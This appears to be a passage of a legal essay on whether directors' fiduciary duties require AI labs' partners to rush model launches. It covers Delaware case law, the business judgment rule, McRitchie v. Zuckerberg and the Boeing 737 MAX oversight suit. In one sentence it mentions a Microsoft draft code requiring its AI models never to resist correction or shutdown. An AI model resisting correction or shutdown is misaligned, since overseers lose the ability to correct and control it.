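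Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, sharply disagreed with Stout's side. In a 2015 article that Bainbridge quotes, he accused scholars of pretending that directors don't have to make "stockholder welfare the sole end of corporate governance." He qualified that duty with the phrase "within the limits of their legal discretion," and those limits are wide. The article is good evidence of how Delaware's judges understand their own law, though it isn't a ruling. David Yosifon, a law professor, has also concluded that Delaware requires shareholder primacy, even though he wants directors to serve workers and consumers as well.

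Todd Henderson of the University of Chicago took a middle position. In an abstract published by Legal History Blog (2007), he described shareholder wealth maximization as "a standard of conduct for officers and directors, not a legal mandate." Directors ought to aim at it, but the law protects many decisions that depart from it. Bainbridge compares the arrangement to a Tootsie Pop lollipop. The duty is the chewy center, and the business judgment rule is the hard shell that usually keeps judges from reaching it.

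For Delaware companies, Bainbridge and Strine have the stronger argument about what directors should aim at, but Stout was closer to the truth about what courts will enforce. So the first step of the defence is right if it means that directors must try to benefit shareholders over time. They don't have to pick whichever option looks most profitable, and a court would not work out which one that was.

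### Britain and Canada

Section 172 of the Companies Act 2006 sets out Britain's "enlightened shareholder value" approach. Directors must do what they consider, in good faith, most likely to promote the company's success for the benefit of its members, meaning its shareholders. The test is whether the directors honestly believed their decision would do so. They must also consider, among other things, the decision's long-term consequences and the company's reputation for high standards of conduct.

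Canada's Supreme Court went further from shareholder primacy in 2008. Investors had agreed to buy BCE, the parent of the telephone company Bell Canada, largely with borrowed money. Bell Canada's bondholders objected because the new debt would make their bonds less valuable. The judges said that directors owe their duty to the corporation, and that no rule puts shareholders first in every conflict. Directors could also consider employees, creditors, consumers, governments and the environment. The bondholders still lost because the directors had made a reasonable choice. A Canadian director therefore has more legal room to protect the public, but a director who favors shareholders may still win in court.

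Ahern's *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is about companies that adopt AI rather than those that develop it. She considers the duty to act in a company's best interests flexible enough to cover decisions about AI, but notes that it is "rarely enforced." Employees who lose their jobs to AI can do very little to enforce it themselves.

### What this means for a launch date

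Stout and Bainbridge disagreed about the purpose of a corporation, but a director who followed either of them could choose not to hurry an AI lab. Bainbridge, who defends the duty to maximize shareholder value, writes that no serious judge or scholar thinks it means short-term profit. He has no doubt that the business judgment rule would protect a cigarette company's directors if they voluntarily stopped all advertising, knowing they would sell fewer cigarettes. Directors of an AI lab's partner who supported more safety testing would have an easier case to make, since the testing could also protect profits.

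Neither Ford nor craigslist's controlling owners, Newmark and Buckmaster, lost for being slow or careful. Ford lost on the dividend because he said that profit was incidental. Macey wrote that the important thing was "not what Mr. Ford did, but what he said he was doing." Newmark and Buckmaster lost because they had used their control against another shareholder and defended the poison pill with a policy of not maximizing the company's value. The courts did not make any of these men pay damages. The Michigan judges ordered the company to distribute money it already had, and Chandler undid two of the craigslist board's measures.

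The rulings could still make directors more cautious about what they say. In September 2026, the biggest labs endorsed putting safety ahead of growth even at a cost. A director of an ordinary Delaware corporation who said the same would be wise to add that a catastrophe would hurt shareholders too. That is usually true, and it is the kind of business argument Ford declined to make.

The duty may also affect directors who misunderstand it. Bainbridge quotes the scholars Miriam Cherry and Judd Sneirson, who wrote that the Ford case had taken on a life of its own in the "minds and hearts of American businesspeople." An executive might sincerely believe that the law requires the fastest launch. That belief would help explain why the executive hurried, but it would be legally mistaken, and a company with Microsoft's lawyers could easily correct it.

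A board would be in the hardest position if it delayed a model for the public's benefit while admitting that shareholders would lose money, even in the long run. A shareholder who sued could cite both rulings and would have a serious argument under Delaware law. Ford came close to such an admission in his testimony, but the court still let him build his factory.

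## Shlensky v. Wrigley: the business judgment rule

Philip Wrigley, the president of the Chicago Cubs, was blunter than Henry Ford. According to a shareholder who sued him, he admitted that he didn't care whether night games would help the team financially. He refused to install lights at Wrigley Field because he considered baseball a "daytime sport" and thought night games would harm the neighborhood. The suit never reached trial, and in 1968 an Illinois appeals court upheld its dismissal. *Shlensky v. Wrigley* is an obvious case to cite against the third step of the defence, the claim that courts will hold directors liable if they don't put profit first.

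### The fight over the lights

William Shlensky was a 27-year-old Chicago lawyer who owned two shares in the Cubs, according to the Illinois Courts website. In 1966 he sued the team's directors, including Wrigley, who owned 80% of the shares, and asked the court to order them to install lights.

Harvard law professor Einer Elhauge sets out Shlensky's allegations in *Sacrificing Corporate Profits in the Public Interest* (2005). Every other major league team had installed lights to raise attendance and revenue. The Cubs drew bigger crowds on the road, where they played at night, than at home. On weekdays they drew fewer people than the Chicago White Sox, who played night games in the same city, but on weekends, when both teams played in daylight, their attendance was the same. Shlensky said the extra ticket sales would more than pay for the lights, and that the other directors had gone along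 with Wrigley even though they knew his reasons were personal.

Judges deciding whether to dismiss a case at this stage normally assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, but Shlensky still lost. The court reasoned that a declining neighborhood might eventually reduce attendance or the value of the team's property, so Wrigley's concern for the neighborhood wasn't necessarily contrary to shareholders' interests. It didn't ask whether he had actually considered attendance or property values. Motives would matter only if there was fraud, illegality or a conflict of interest. The court said it was beyond its "jurisdiction and ability" to decide whether night games would be profitable.

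The judges also faulted Shlensky's complaint for not alleging that the other teams made more profit after installing lights, or that the Cubs' extra revenue would cover the cost of running and maintaining them. Elhauge doubts that bad drafting explains the result, because courts usually give plaintiffs a chance to fix such mistakes.

Residents shared Wrigley's worry about the neighborhood. Murray writes in *#Shortstops*, an article for the Baseball Hall of Fame, that they feared noise, public drunkenness and vandalism. After the Tribune Company bought the team in 1981 and began to consider lights, a residents' group persuaded the state legislature to ban them.

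The Cubs began playing night games at Wrigley Field in August 1988, after threats from television broadcasters and others. Jeremy Telman, a law professor, said in Marketplace's *The Price of Profits* (2016) that the team wouldn't have been economically viable without them. Shlensky may well have been right about the money, but this doesn't contradict the judges, who had refused to decide whether he was.

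H2O's online casebook *Shlensky v. Wrigley* notes that the company that owned the Cubs was a Delaware corporation. An Illinois ruling doesn't bind judges in Delaware or Washington, but Delaware's business judgment rule is similar.

### How the rule works

The rule applies only when directors have made an identifiable business judgment, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Unnecessary Business Judgment Rule* (2013). A board's failure to notice a problem falls under the duty of oversight instead.

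If the directors did decide something, the court presumes that they decided it properly, and the shareholder has to overcome that presumption. *The Duty of Care and the Business Judgment Rule* quotes a list of ways to do so from the Delaware Supreme Court's opinion in *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000). A shareholder can show that the directors had a personal interest in the decision or lacked independence, that they acted in bad faith, that the decision had no rational business purpose, or that they were grossly negligent in informing themselves.

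Personal interest usually means money. A director who votes for the company to buy his building has a conflict, but one who votes for a safety measure because she cares about the public does not. Elhauge found one Delaware opinion suggesting that "hatred, lust, envy, revenge" or similar feelings might also count, but the remark wasn't needed to decide the case.

Bad faith includes knowingly breaking the law and deliberately neglecting one's duties. Gross negligence is much worse than an ordinary mistake. The best-known example of gross negligence is *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, a 1985 Delaware case. The directors of Trans Union, a railcar leasing company, approved its sale after a two-hour meeting, without reading the merger agreement or ordering a study of what the company was worth. The Delaware Supreme Court held that they had been grossly negligent, even though the price was well above the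 market price of the shares.

If a shareholder overcomes the presumption, the directors can still win by proving that the decision was fair to the company. Newmark and Buckmaster failed to prove this about their offer of new craigslist shares.

Scholars disagree about what courts do when they apply the rule. *The Business Judgment Rule as Abstention Doctrine* (Bainbridge, 2004) contrasts the view that courts review directors' decisions under a lenient standard with the view that courts decline to review them at all, as the Illinois judges did. The difference matters in practice because lenient review lets more suits survive their early stages, and a company may pay to settle a weak suit that it can't quickly get dismissed. A director could reasonably worry about that expense, though it is far less serious than losing the suit.

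After *Van Gorkom*, Delaware further protected directors by letting companies put a clause in their charters (founding documents) that frees directors from paying damages for carelessness, including gross negligence. The clause can't protect a director who acted in bad faith, knowingly broke the law or took an improper personal benefit, and courts can still block a careless decision before it takes effect. By 2005, according to Elhauge, about forty other states had similar statutes, and well over 90% of Delaware corporations had adopted such a clause. Washington, where Microsoft is incorporated, also allows one.

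The rule is much weaker when a company is up for sale and *Revlon* requires its directors to get the best price. Elhauge's explanation is that managers who are about to leave have less to fear from angry customers, falling share prices or shareholder votes, so courts have more reason to supervise them.

The exception is narrow. In 1989, Time Inc.'s directors turned down Paramount's offer of $200 a share because they preferred their own plan to combine with Warner Communications. The Delaware Supreme Court let them go ahead, holding that directors, not shareholders, choose the period over which a company pursues its goals. Setting a launch date for an AI model doesn't put a company up for sale, so *Revlon* gives a partner's directors no reason to rush.

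### Changes in Delaware and Texas since 2025

Delaware and Texas have both made it harder for shareholders to sue. Delaware's Senate Bill 21 (SB 21), signed in March 2025, mainly concerns deals between a company and a shareholder who controls it. The people involved in such a deal can gain protection from damages and court orders if it is approved by an informed committee of disinterested directors or by disinterested minority shareholders, though some deals need both approvals. The law also narrowed the company records that shareholders can usually demand, which makes it harder to find out what directors knew.

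Almost as soon as SB 21 became law, Clearway Energy shareholder Thomas Rutledge challenged the company's $117 million purchase of assets from its controlling shareholder, according to Mondaq's *SB 21 Survives*. He argued that SB 21 unlawfully limited the Court of Chancery's powers and wiped out claims that shareholders already had. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected both arguments on February 27, 2026 (Reed Smith, *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21*). Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions* (2026) advised companies that wanted the protection to get the disinterested approvals.

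SB 21 is more relevant to financial deals between AI partners than to the choice of a launch date. It could protect a deal in which a controlling shareholder sells computing power to the company it controls. But a shareholder with less than half the votes counts as controlling only if it has at least a third of the votes or the right to elect most of the directors, among other requirements. A 27% stake like Microsoft's in OpenAI would be less than a third.

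Texas went further two months later with Senate Bill 29, which wrote the business judgment rule into the state's code. The Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) describes the aim as making Texas "the corporate law capital of America" and shielding directors from "frivolous suits." Winstead's *Texas Codifies Business Judgment Rule and Reforms Derivative Actions* explains that courts must presume directors and officers acted in good faith, on an informed basis, in the company's interests, and in line with the law and the company's governing documents. The presumption covers publicly traded companies and any others that opt in.

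To overcome it, a shareholder must prove fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of the law or an act beyond the company's legal powers. Gross negligence alone is no longer enough. Katten's *Texas Governor Signs New Business Friendly Governance Law* says the protection also covers claims about loyalty and about deals with interested parties, and that anyone alleging fraud must describe the circumstances in detail.

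Eligible Texas companies can also bar derivative suits by shareholders who own less than a chosen percentage of the shares, up to 3%, according to *Texas Corporate Law*, an online guide. At a company worth $1 trillion, 3% would be $30 billion of stock. Such a rule would have barred the suit by Shlensky, who owned two shares.

Neither law governs Microsoft's directors. But a claim by directors of a Delaware or Texas corporation that shareholders would have sued over a cautious decision is now weaker than it was before 2025.

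### A lab asks for three more months

Suppose an AI lab asks a partner to accept a three-month delay so that the lab can finish testing a model. The partner plans to use the model in its products and expects the delay to cost it $500 million in profit. Its directors read the lab's report, question their own engineers and agree to the delay. A shareholder then brings a derivative suit.

In Delaware, the shareholder would first have to ask the board to sue, or explain why the directors couldn't consider that request fairly. The shareholder would then have to overcome the business judgment rule.

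| What the shareholder could try to prove | Evidence that might work | The problem in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | Most of the directors had invested in a rival lab | Concern for the public is not a financial interest |
| Bad faith | The directors meant to harm the company | They had an honest reason to wait |
| No rational purpose | The delay couldn't possibly help the company | Testing could prevent lawsuits, a recall or a quarrel with the lab |
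| Gross negligence | The directors agreed without reading or asking anything | They read the report and questioned the engineers |

The shareholder would also struggle to prove a loss. Elhauge asks how a court could know that lights at Wrigley Field would have earned more than another relief pitcher. A judge would face the same difficulty with the AI model, since the partner could use its engineers and computing power for something else during those three months. A charter clause would also usually rule out damages if carelessness were the only proven fault.

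The directors can even defend the delay on purely financial grounds. If they believe more testing would cut the chance of a $30 billion disaster from 3% to 1%, waiting reduces the expected loss by $600 million (2% of $30 billion), which is more than the $500 million it costs.

Other directors might read the same report and conclude that testing would cut the risk only from 2% to 1%. The expected saving would then be $300 million, and they could decide to press the lab to launch on time. The rule protects them too. A judge wouldn't decide which board had the better estimate, and nobody can estimate the risk of a new AI model very precisely.

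Directors who pressed for the launch would lose the rule's protection if they knew the launch was illegal or the safety report was false. The rule also doesn't stop people harmed by the model from suing the company under other laws.

Both boards have obeyed the law, so neither can say that the law required its choice. It isn't clear that the business judgment rule would cover Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India, since nothing in the published accounts suggests that Microsoft's directors decided to skip the joint safety review.

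### Elhauge's case for giving up some profit

So far the cautious board has been able to say that waiting might pay. Elhauge argues that managers can also give up some profit for the public's sake. He imagines a timber company that declines to clear-cut its forests, even though clear-cutting is legal and its managers admit it would earn more, even in the long run.

Much of this freedom follows from the business judgment rule, since managers can nearly always link a decision to future profit, for instance through goodwill or avoiding new regulation. To remove this freedom, courts would have to decide for themselves what would maximize profit, and they adopted the rule because they are bad at making that decision.

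Elhauge also finds that the law explicitly permits companies to consider more than profit. Every state lets companies give to charity, and when he wrote, thirty states had statutes allowing directors to consider groups such as workers, customers and local communities. The American Law Institute, an influential body of judges, lawyers and scholars, says that companies may take ethics into account even if doing so reduces their profits. Elhauge adds that laws on the duty of care never define "the best interests of the corporation," the phrase in Washington's statute, as the interests of shareholders alone.

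His economic argument is that law can't prevent every kind of harmful conduct, so society also relies on conscience and public disapproval. Managers of a large company see the harm it does and have to answer for it, but shareholders rarely do. If courts enforced a strict duty to maximize profit, he argues, they would hand power to whichever shareholder cared least about other people.

He thinks the freedom has limits. Managers may not give the company away, and he suggests that they should be able to cut existing profits by up to about 10%. He draws the figure from the religious tithe, the tax limit on deductions for corporate donations, and examples given by the American Law Institute. In one of those examples, a company may forgo 10% of its profits by refusing a computer sale that would hurt foreign policy. In another, a company may not run an unprofitable plant indefinitely at a cost of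 more than 25%.

The limit is looser for profit that a company has never earned. Elhauge found no case requiring managers to adopt a new, harsher practice because it would raise profits by more than 10%. A partner that agrees to delay a new AI model mostly gives up profit it has never earned. The delay would be harder to defend if existing customers left in the meantime.

For Delaware companies, Elhauge's claim that managers may openly sacrifice profit is weaker than his claim about the business judgment rule. He relies on a 1985 ruling that stockholders' interests are not "a controlling factor" in responding to a takeover bid, but *Revlon* soon limited that ruling by requiring some related benefit for stockholders. He also wrote that no court seemed ever to have stopped managers from sacrificing profit for the public. Chandler's craigslist ruling, five years later, counts against that claim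 but doesn't refute it, because Chandler also found that the directors really wanted to punish eBay.

Another law professor, Donohue, in *Comment on Elhauge*, describes a more conventional view, close to Bainbridge's, that the duty is real but courts don't enforce it in practice. Donohue writes that a manager with good legal advice can protect almost any decision by "invoking the appropriate words." On either view, the cautious directors in the example would be safe if they explained how waiting might help the company.

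But they would be equally free to ignore the public. Elhauge acknowledges that the law allows managers to sacrifice profit but does not require them to.

### Companies that held back

Nadella's statements in September 2026 are a recent example of restraint, at least in words. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for AI development to slow down, and Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Backs AI Evaluators Amid ‘Slowdown’ Debate* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google's Demis Hassabis had backed him. Nadella then wrote on X that he welcomed "deliberate pacing" to get alignment right, so that AI systems reliably do what people intend. IANS's *AI not worth pursuing unless it helps humanity* (2026) reported that he also supported "embedded evaluators," outside experts who work within a lab to check its models. But in the same post, he said the industry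 needed to "accelerate and spread the benefits of AI."

He gave a similarly qualified answer on the *All-In* podcast when asked whether labs really needed to slow down. He stressed wide access to AI and competition between companies, but he also compared dangerous behavior in an AI system to a database bug that destroys customers' data, and said that a lab that finds such a fault should stop and fix it. *微软CEO纳德拉：企业必须掌握AI主权，避免过度依赖单一大模型* (林, 2026), a Chinese-language account, reports the exchange.

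Microsoft's conduct is harder to interpret. *Microsoft AI CEO Agrees* (Duprey, 2026), an article on an investment site, reports that the company published a draft code of conduct for its own AI models that week. The code would require them never to resist correction or shutdown, and Microsoft planned to use it in training future models after six weeks of public comment. That was a practical step, but it didn't delay a product. Microsoft also spent about $116 billion on data centers and other long-term assets in the financial year that ended in June, before Nadella's post, so that spending isn't evidence that he ignored his own advice. But Microsoft launched OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its Foundry platform that same month, and it hasn't publicly identified any launch that it gave up or delayed for "deliberate pacing."

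No shareholder appears to have sued Microsoft's directors over Nadella's remarks. This proves little, because a shareholder wouldn't have much to sue over until the company lost money by acting on those remarks.

In May 2021 Google announced LaMDA, a language model designed for conversation, but chose not to release a chatbot to the general public. Two of the researchers behind LaMDA, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, left that year to found their own chatbot company. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told employees that Google had to be more careful than a startup because wrong answers would do more damage to its reputation. Protecting the company's reputation is a business reason that would easily satisfy the business judgment rule.

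Google's restraint ended in February 2023, when it announced its own chatbot, Bard. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day after an advertisement showed Bard making a factual mistake. Hinton, who left a few months later, thought Google had acted responsibly until Microsoft added a chatbot to Bing. Nobody seems to have brought a fiduciary suit against Alphabet's directors for waiting. Google hurried because a rival had moved first, and investors can punish a company for falling behind without going to court.

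In February 2014, the American pharmacy chain CVS announced that it would stop selling tobacco, and it did so that September. It expected to lose about $2 billion a year in revenue and about 17 cents a share in profit. It had earned roughly $4 a share the year before, so the expected loss was a little over 4% of profits, well within Elhauge's 10%.

CVS is a Delaware corporation, and its managers presented the decision to stop selling cigarettes as a business decision rather than charity. They said that selling cigarettes was inconsistent with the company's purpose in health care, and they expected new business to make up for the lost profit. A hospital or insurer choosing a pharmacy partner might well prefer one that didn't sell cigarettes.

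No shareholder seems to have brought a fiduciary suit over the decision. Shareholders may have had little desire to sue, since CVS's share price rose by about a third in 2014. Anyone who did sue would also have had to overcome the business judgment rule.

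## McRitchie v. Zuckerberg: harm to people outside the company

The directors who agreed to a three-month delay could justify it on financial grounds because they expected the partner to bear the full cost of a disaster. But much of that cost would often fall on other people. In 2022 James McRitchie sued over this kind of harm as a shareholder in Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. He accused founder Mark Zuckerberg and Meta's other directors of raising the company's profits in ways that harmed society. They answered that Delaware law required them to manage Meta for the company's sake alone, and that they had done so.

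That answer is probably the closest any large technology company has come to making the fiduciary defence in court. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, Vice Chancellor Travis Laster (2024) agreed with the directors about whom they served and dismissed the suit, but he didn't hold that the law required them to harm anyone.

### Shareholders who own the whole market

McRitchie is well known for putting proposals to a vote at companies' annual meetings. According to *DE Chancery Confirms Fiduciary Duties are Firm-Specific* (2024), he had the support of The Shareholder Commons, a nonprofit that promotes "beta stewardship," the idea that investors should care more about the return on the market as a whole (beta) than about any one company.

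McRitchie's argument began with the standard statement that directors owe their duties to the corporation and its stockholders. Sensible stockholders diversify, spreading their money over many companies so that no single failure can ruin them. Institutions owned 75% of Meta's publicly traded shares in June 2023, and the law requires many of them to diversify. A diversified investor's returns depend mostly on the market, which follows the economy over time. A company that earns more by damaging the economy may therefore leave its typical shareholder poorer. He concluded that directors who serve that shareholder must manage the company in the way that is best for the economy.

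The same reasoning would apply to an AI partner. A fund that owns shares in Microsoft probably also owns shares in banks, insurers and hospital companies, and a badly tested model could damage all of them.

McRitchie took examples of harm from press reports about internal Meta documents that a whistleblower had disclosed, including a 2021 series in *The Wall Street Journal*. Meta's researchers had reported that heavier use of Instagram worsened body image problems for one in three teenage girls. The company had also changed Facebook's algorithm to favor reshared posts, which increased use of the site. Employees warned in internal memos that it had become "an angrier place," but Zuckerberg allegedly refused fixes that would have reduced use. McRitchie also contrasted the $5 billion that Meta cited as safety spending with the $44 billion it spent buying back shares in 2021. Laster assumed that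 these allegations were true and did not have to decide whether they were.

McRitchie also claimed that Zuckerberg had a conflict of interest. Zuckerberg owned about $67.6 billion of Meta stock, so he gained when Meta beat the market, even if it did so by hurting other companies. If that counted as a conflict, the directors would have to prove that their decisions were fair. Judges would then have to decide whether Meta's business had harmed the economy. As a fallback, McRitchie proposed a pilot program that would apply his rule only to companies large enough to affect the whole economy.

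### Why Laster rejected the theory

Laster held that directors owe their duties to shareholders as owners of that one company, regardless of what else those shareholders own. He thought the point so basic that no Delaware judge had felt the need to state it. In Orrick's *Delaware Court Affirms Foundational Principle of Directors’ Fiduciary Duties* (2024), Meta's lawyers called it a matter of first impression, meaning that no court had ruled on it directly. Laster therefore had to infer the rule from cases about other questions.

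*Revlon* was one of them. The company had exchanged some of its shareholders' stock for notes, a form of debt. When its directors chose a buyer, they favored one that had promised to support the value of those notes. The Delaware Supreme Court held that this breached their duty to shareholders, even though the noteholders had been shareholders weeks before and many probably still owned shares. Laster reasoned that if directors couldn't put shareholders' interests as lenders first, they had no duty to consider shareholders' interests as owners of other companies.

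He found more evidence in how judges review takeovers. A diversified investor often owns shares in both the buyer and the target, so a higher price mostly shifts value between the investor's own holdings. Delaware judges still examine closely whether the target's shareholders were paid enough. They also treat a director's large shareholding as a reason to trust the director's motives, which is the reverse of what McRitchie wanted. This is strong support for his reading of the law, but it doesn't show that the law is good.

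Laster was more tentative on that question. He cited two law professors, Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock, who argue that what is good for a portfolio can be bad for the public. Someone who owns every company in an industry would like them to compete less, produce less and charge more. For example, an investor with shares in Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon might welcome a slower AI race, but might also welcome higher AI prices. Another professor, Richard Booth, had pointed out that investors hold different portfolios, so directors wouldn't know whose to favor.

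Laster also corrected McRitchie's description of the existing rule in a way that weakens the fiduciary defence. McRitchie had claimed that directors who serve a single company cannot consider the wider harm their decisions cause. "That is not true," Laster wrote. A company that does enough damage to become a "pariah" will not create lasting value for its shareholders, so directors "can and should" weigh the effects on society when they decide what will serve the company in the long run.

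Meta had described McRitchie's claims as "antithetical to core foundations of Delaware law," according to Kramer Levin's *Court Dismisses Stockholder Suit Against Meta*. But to win, Meta only had to show that its directors owed no duty to shareholders as owners of other companies, not that the law had forced it to favor reshared posts or leave Instagram as it was. McRitchie had attacked Meta's whole business model rather than a particular decision, so Laster had no reason to ask whether the directors could have chosen differently. Nothing in his ruling suggests that they would have breached their duty by making Instagram safer for teenagers.

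### Externalities and the limits of corporate law

Laster thought McRitchie's strongest argument was about externalities, which he called "a serious concern." He noted that governments can respond to an externality such as pollution by banning the activity that causes it, taxing it or subsidizing a cleaner alternative.

He doubted that Delaware could do the same through directors' duties. The state has only about a million people and can't force anyone to incorporate there. If its legislature tried to regulate externalities for the whole country, companies that objected could move to another state. He concluded that anyone who asks more of state corporate law has picked "the wrong tool for the job."

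Leo Strine had taken much the same view as a Delaware judge. He expected for-profit companies to seek profit by every legal means, and he wanted governments to protect workers and the environment through stronger regulation. But Laster acknowledged in a footnote that Strine has become more sympathetic to changing corporate law since leaving the bench. In 2021 Strine wrote that the economic elite uses corporate power to make the political process worse at protecting people. This is a serious problem for leaving externalities to regulators, because the companies that cause the harm can lobby against the rules. Even so, Strine advised directors to use their existing discretion to respect everyone affected by the company, as long as they also tried to benefit shareholders.

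### Breaking the law for profit

Directors are not allowed to treat a legal penalty as just another business cost. In the early 1980s, the legal scholars Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel argued that managers should violate economic regulations when doing so is profitable. On this view, often called "law as price," a fine measures how much the government wants a company to sacrifice to comply. Taken to an extreme, this view would give directors a duty to shareholders to break the law whenever the fine was smaller than the gain.

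Delaware has rejected this idea completely. Laster wrote that it might pass in an economics course but "gets an F in a class on Delaware corporate law." He quoted Strine's line that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers," from a 2011 case about the coal company Massey Energy. An explosion at a Massey mine had killed 29 workers the year before, and shareholders accused the company's directors and officers of failing to monitor safety, according to Potter Anderson's *In re Massey Energy Company Derivative and Class Action Litigation*.

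Laster had already applied this limit to Meta. In 2012 a Federal Trade Commission order required the company, then called Facebook, to protect its users' privacy. The company later agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty over charges that it had violated the order, and shareholders brought a derivative suit against Zuckerberg and others. In May 2023 Laster refused to dismiss the main claims. He described the complaint as a story of directors who knew about lawbreaking and "either went along with it or consciously disregarded it," according to The D&O Diary's *Court Denies Dismissal Motion in Facebook User Data Privacy Derivative Suit* (2023).

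Within a year, the same judge dismissed a suit about harm to society at large but let shareholders pursue another, against much the same people, over violations of a government order. The second case went to trial in July 2025 and settled after one day of testimony, so the court never ruled on whether the directors had breached their duty. Shareholders had originally sought at least $7 billion. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026) reported that a Delaware court had approved a settlement of $190 million, to be paid by insurers. That is less than two days of Meta's profit at its 2021 rate, so the rule may deter directors less than Laster's language suggests.

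The rule also protects the public only where another law already does. If no law requires a partner to finish testing a model before launch, the partner's directors break no law by launching it early.

### How a charter could change the duty

Laster pointed out that companies can change their directors' duties without waiting for judges or legislators. He described three kinds of charter clause that founders or shareholders could use and drafted an example of each.

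| Kind of clause | Laster's example, in brief | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| A limited purpose | The company may pursue only businesses that don't profit at the expense of the whole economy | A shareholder could ask a court to cancel actions outside that purpose |
| A limit on powers | Directors may use their powers only for the benefit of diversified investors | Directors would have to run the company within that limit |
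| A redirected duty | Directors owe their duties for the benefit of stockholders "as diversified investors" | The duty itself would probably change |

For the last of these, he relied partly on the public benefit corporation statute, which shows that Delaware law can require directors to balance profit against other interests.

Most large companies have no such clause, and their directors can't act as if they did. Adopting one could also be difficult. At Meta, for example, Zuckerberg held 13.6% of the equity but a majority of the votes, because his shares carry ten votes each. The other shareholders couldn't have adopted a clause without him. Still, the usual duty is a default that a company can change, and executives who complain that it forces them to harm the public could ask their shareholders to change it.

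### What directors may do voluntarily

Jeffrey Gordon, a law professor at Columbia, agrees that McRitchie had to lose. But in *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, he argues that Laster went too far in insisting that directors think only about their own company. Gordon writes that the business judgment rule protects a board that chooses to reduce externalities, even though courts can't compel it to.

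Gordon's best evidence is that boards already adapt their companies to suit diversified investors. A company that makes both aircraft engines and breakfast cereal might be less likely to go bankrupt than one that makes only engines. But investors who can buy shares in an engine company and a cereal company separately don't need that protection, and they tend to dislike conglomerates. Boards follow that preference even when it makes the individual company riskier, and nobody thinks the directors have breached their duty by doing so.

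Gordon and Laster differ over how far a board could go. Laster lets directors consider outsiders "instrumentally," as a way to increase the company's value over the long term. Gordon says that Delaware law doesn't require a board to maximize profit when doing so creates externalities it wants to avoid, which seems to imply that wanting to avoid them could be reason enough. Laster's version is safer for a director to follow because it fits better with the craigslist ruling. In practice the difference is small, because a board can nearly always give an honest long-term reason for avoiding a disaster.

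Gordon relies on shareholders to limit this freedom by voting out directors whose choices they dislike. That works better at a company with many small owners than at Meta. In 2022 Meta's board opposed four shareholder proposals about the harm its business might do, including one on mental health. Zuckerberg held a majority of the votes, so he could decide the outcome of any ordinary proposal.

### Who pays for a disaster

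A hypothetical example shows how much of the fiduciary defence remains valid. Suppose a partner can launch a lab's new model now and earn $2.0 billion, or wait for more testing and earn $1.5 billion. Launching now carries a 5% chance of a disaster that does $30 billion of harm, and waiting cuts that chance to 2%.

| | Launch now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Profit before any harm | $2.0 billion | $1.5 billion |
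| Expected harm to everyone | $1.5 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Value to the partner if it bears all the harm | $0.5 billion | $0.9 billion |
| Value to the partner if it bears a tenth | $1.85 billion | $1.44 billion |

Launching now has an expected cost of 5% of $30 billion, or $1.5 billion. If the partner had to pay all of it, waiting would be worth $400 million more than launching. If the partner pays only a tenth and other people bear the rest, launching is worth $410 million more to the partner, even though waiting is still $400 million better for everyone overall.

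So the defence is right that the partner has a real incentive to launch early, and directors who care only about its shareholders will feel it. The incentive may be even stronger when launching early risks the worst disasters, because shareholders can't lose more than they invested, and the public would bear any harm beyond what the company could pay.

An incentive to launch still doesn't create a legal duty to launch. In this example, waiting becomes the better choice for the partner once it expects to bear more than about 56% of the harm. Its directors would have to guess that share by considering lawsuits, lost customers, new regulation and damage to any stake the partner held in the lab. The share could be a tenth or nearly all of the harm. As with the three-month delay, the business judgment rule would protect both a board that honestly estimated 60% and waited and one that honestly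 estimated 10% and launched.

McRitchie's rule would have helped the public here, but less than he hoped. Suppose the partner would bear a tenth of the harm and other companies four-tenths, while the remaining half fell on people in ways that share prices don't reflect. An investor who owned an equal slice of every company would then care about only half the harm. Launching would be worth $1.25 billion to all the companies together and waiting only $1.2 billion, so even this investor would prefer to launch. In Meta's case, Gordon similarly finds it far from clear that teenagers' unhappiness lowers the value of the other stocks in a portfolio.

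Changing laws other than corporate law could do more. If a new liability rule made the partner pay for all the harm, its directors' existing duty to shareholders would give them a reason to wait. A law that required the extra testing could work even with a small penalty. If the fine for launching without the testing were $100 million and the partner bore a tenth of the harm, launching would still be worth $1.75 billion to the partner, compared with $1.44 billion for waiting. But in Delaware, directors who knowingly broke that law would breach their duty of loyalty to the company, however much its shareholders gained. The "law as price" view would instead have them launch and pay the fine.

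## The Boeing 737 MAX suit: the duty to oversee safety

In 2011 Boeing was about to lose a very large order from American Airlines to its rival Airbus, which was selling a more fuel-efficient version of its A320. Boeing had been considering an entirely new plane, but decided to put larger engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s, because that would be quicker and cheaper. The engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and Boeing didn't describe the software in the pilots' manual.

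A 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157. Both times, a faulty sensor reading led MCAS to force the nose down repeatedly. The crashes cost Boeing more than $20 billion, according to court documents cited in Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Directors Agree to $237.5 Million 737 Max Settlement* (2021).

OPB (2021) reported that retirement funds for New York state employees and a Colorado pension fund for firefighters and police officers brought a derivative suit. The funds accused Boeing's directors of failing shareholders by neglecting safety. People who use the fiduciary defence warn of the opposite, that shareholders could sue directors for being too careful.

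### The 2021 ruling and the settlement

Boeing is a Delaware corporation, and in September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn of Delaware's Court of Chancery refused to dismiss the main claim against its directors. According to the complaint, which she had to accept as true at that stage, Boeing's board had no committee responsible for airplane safety, didn't regularly discuss the subject, and had no set procedure for managers to report safety problems to it.

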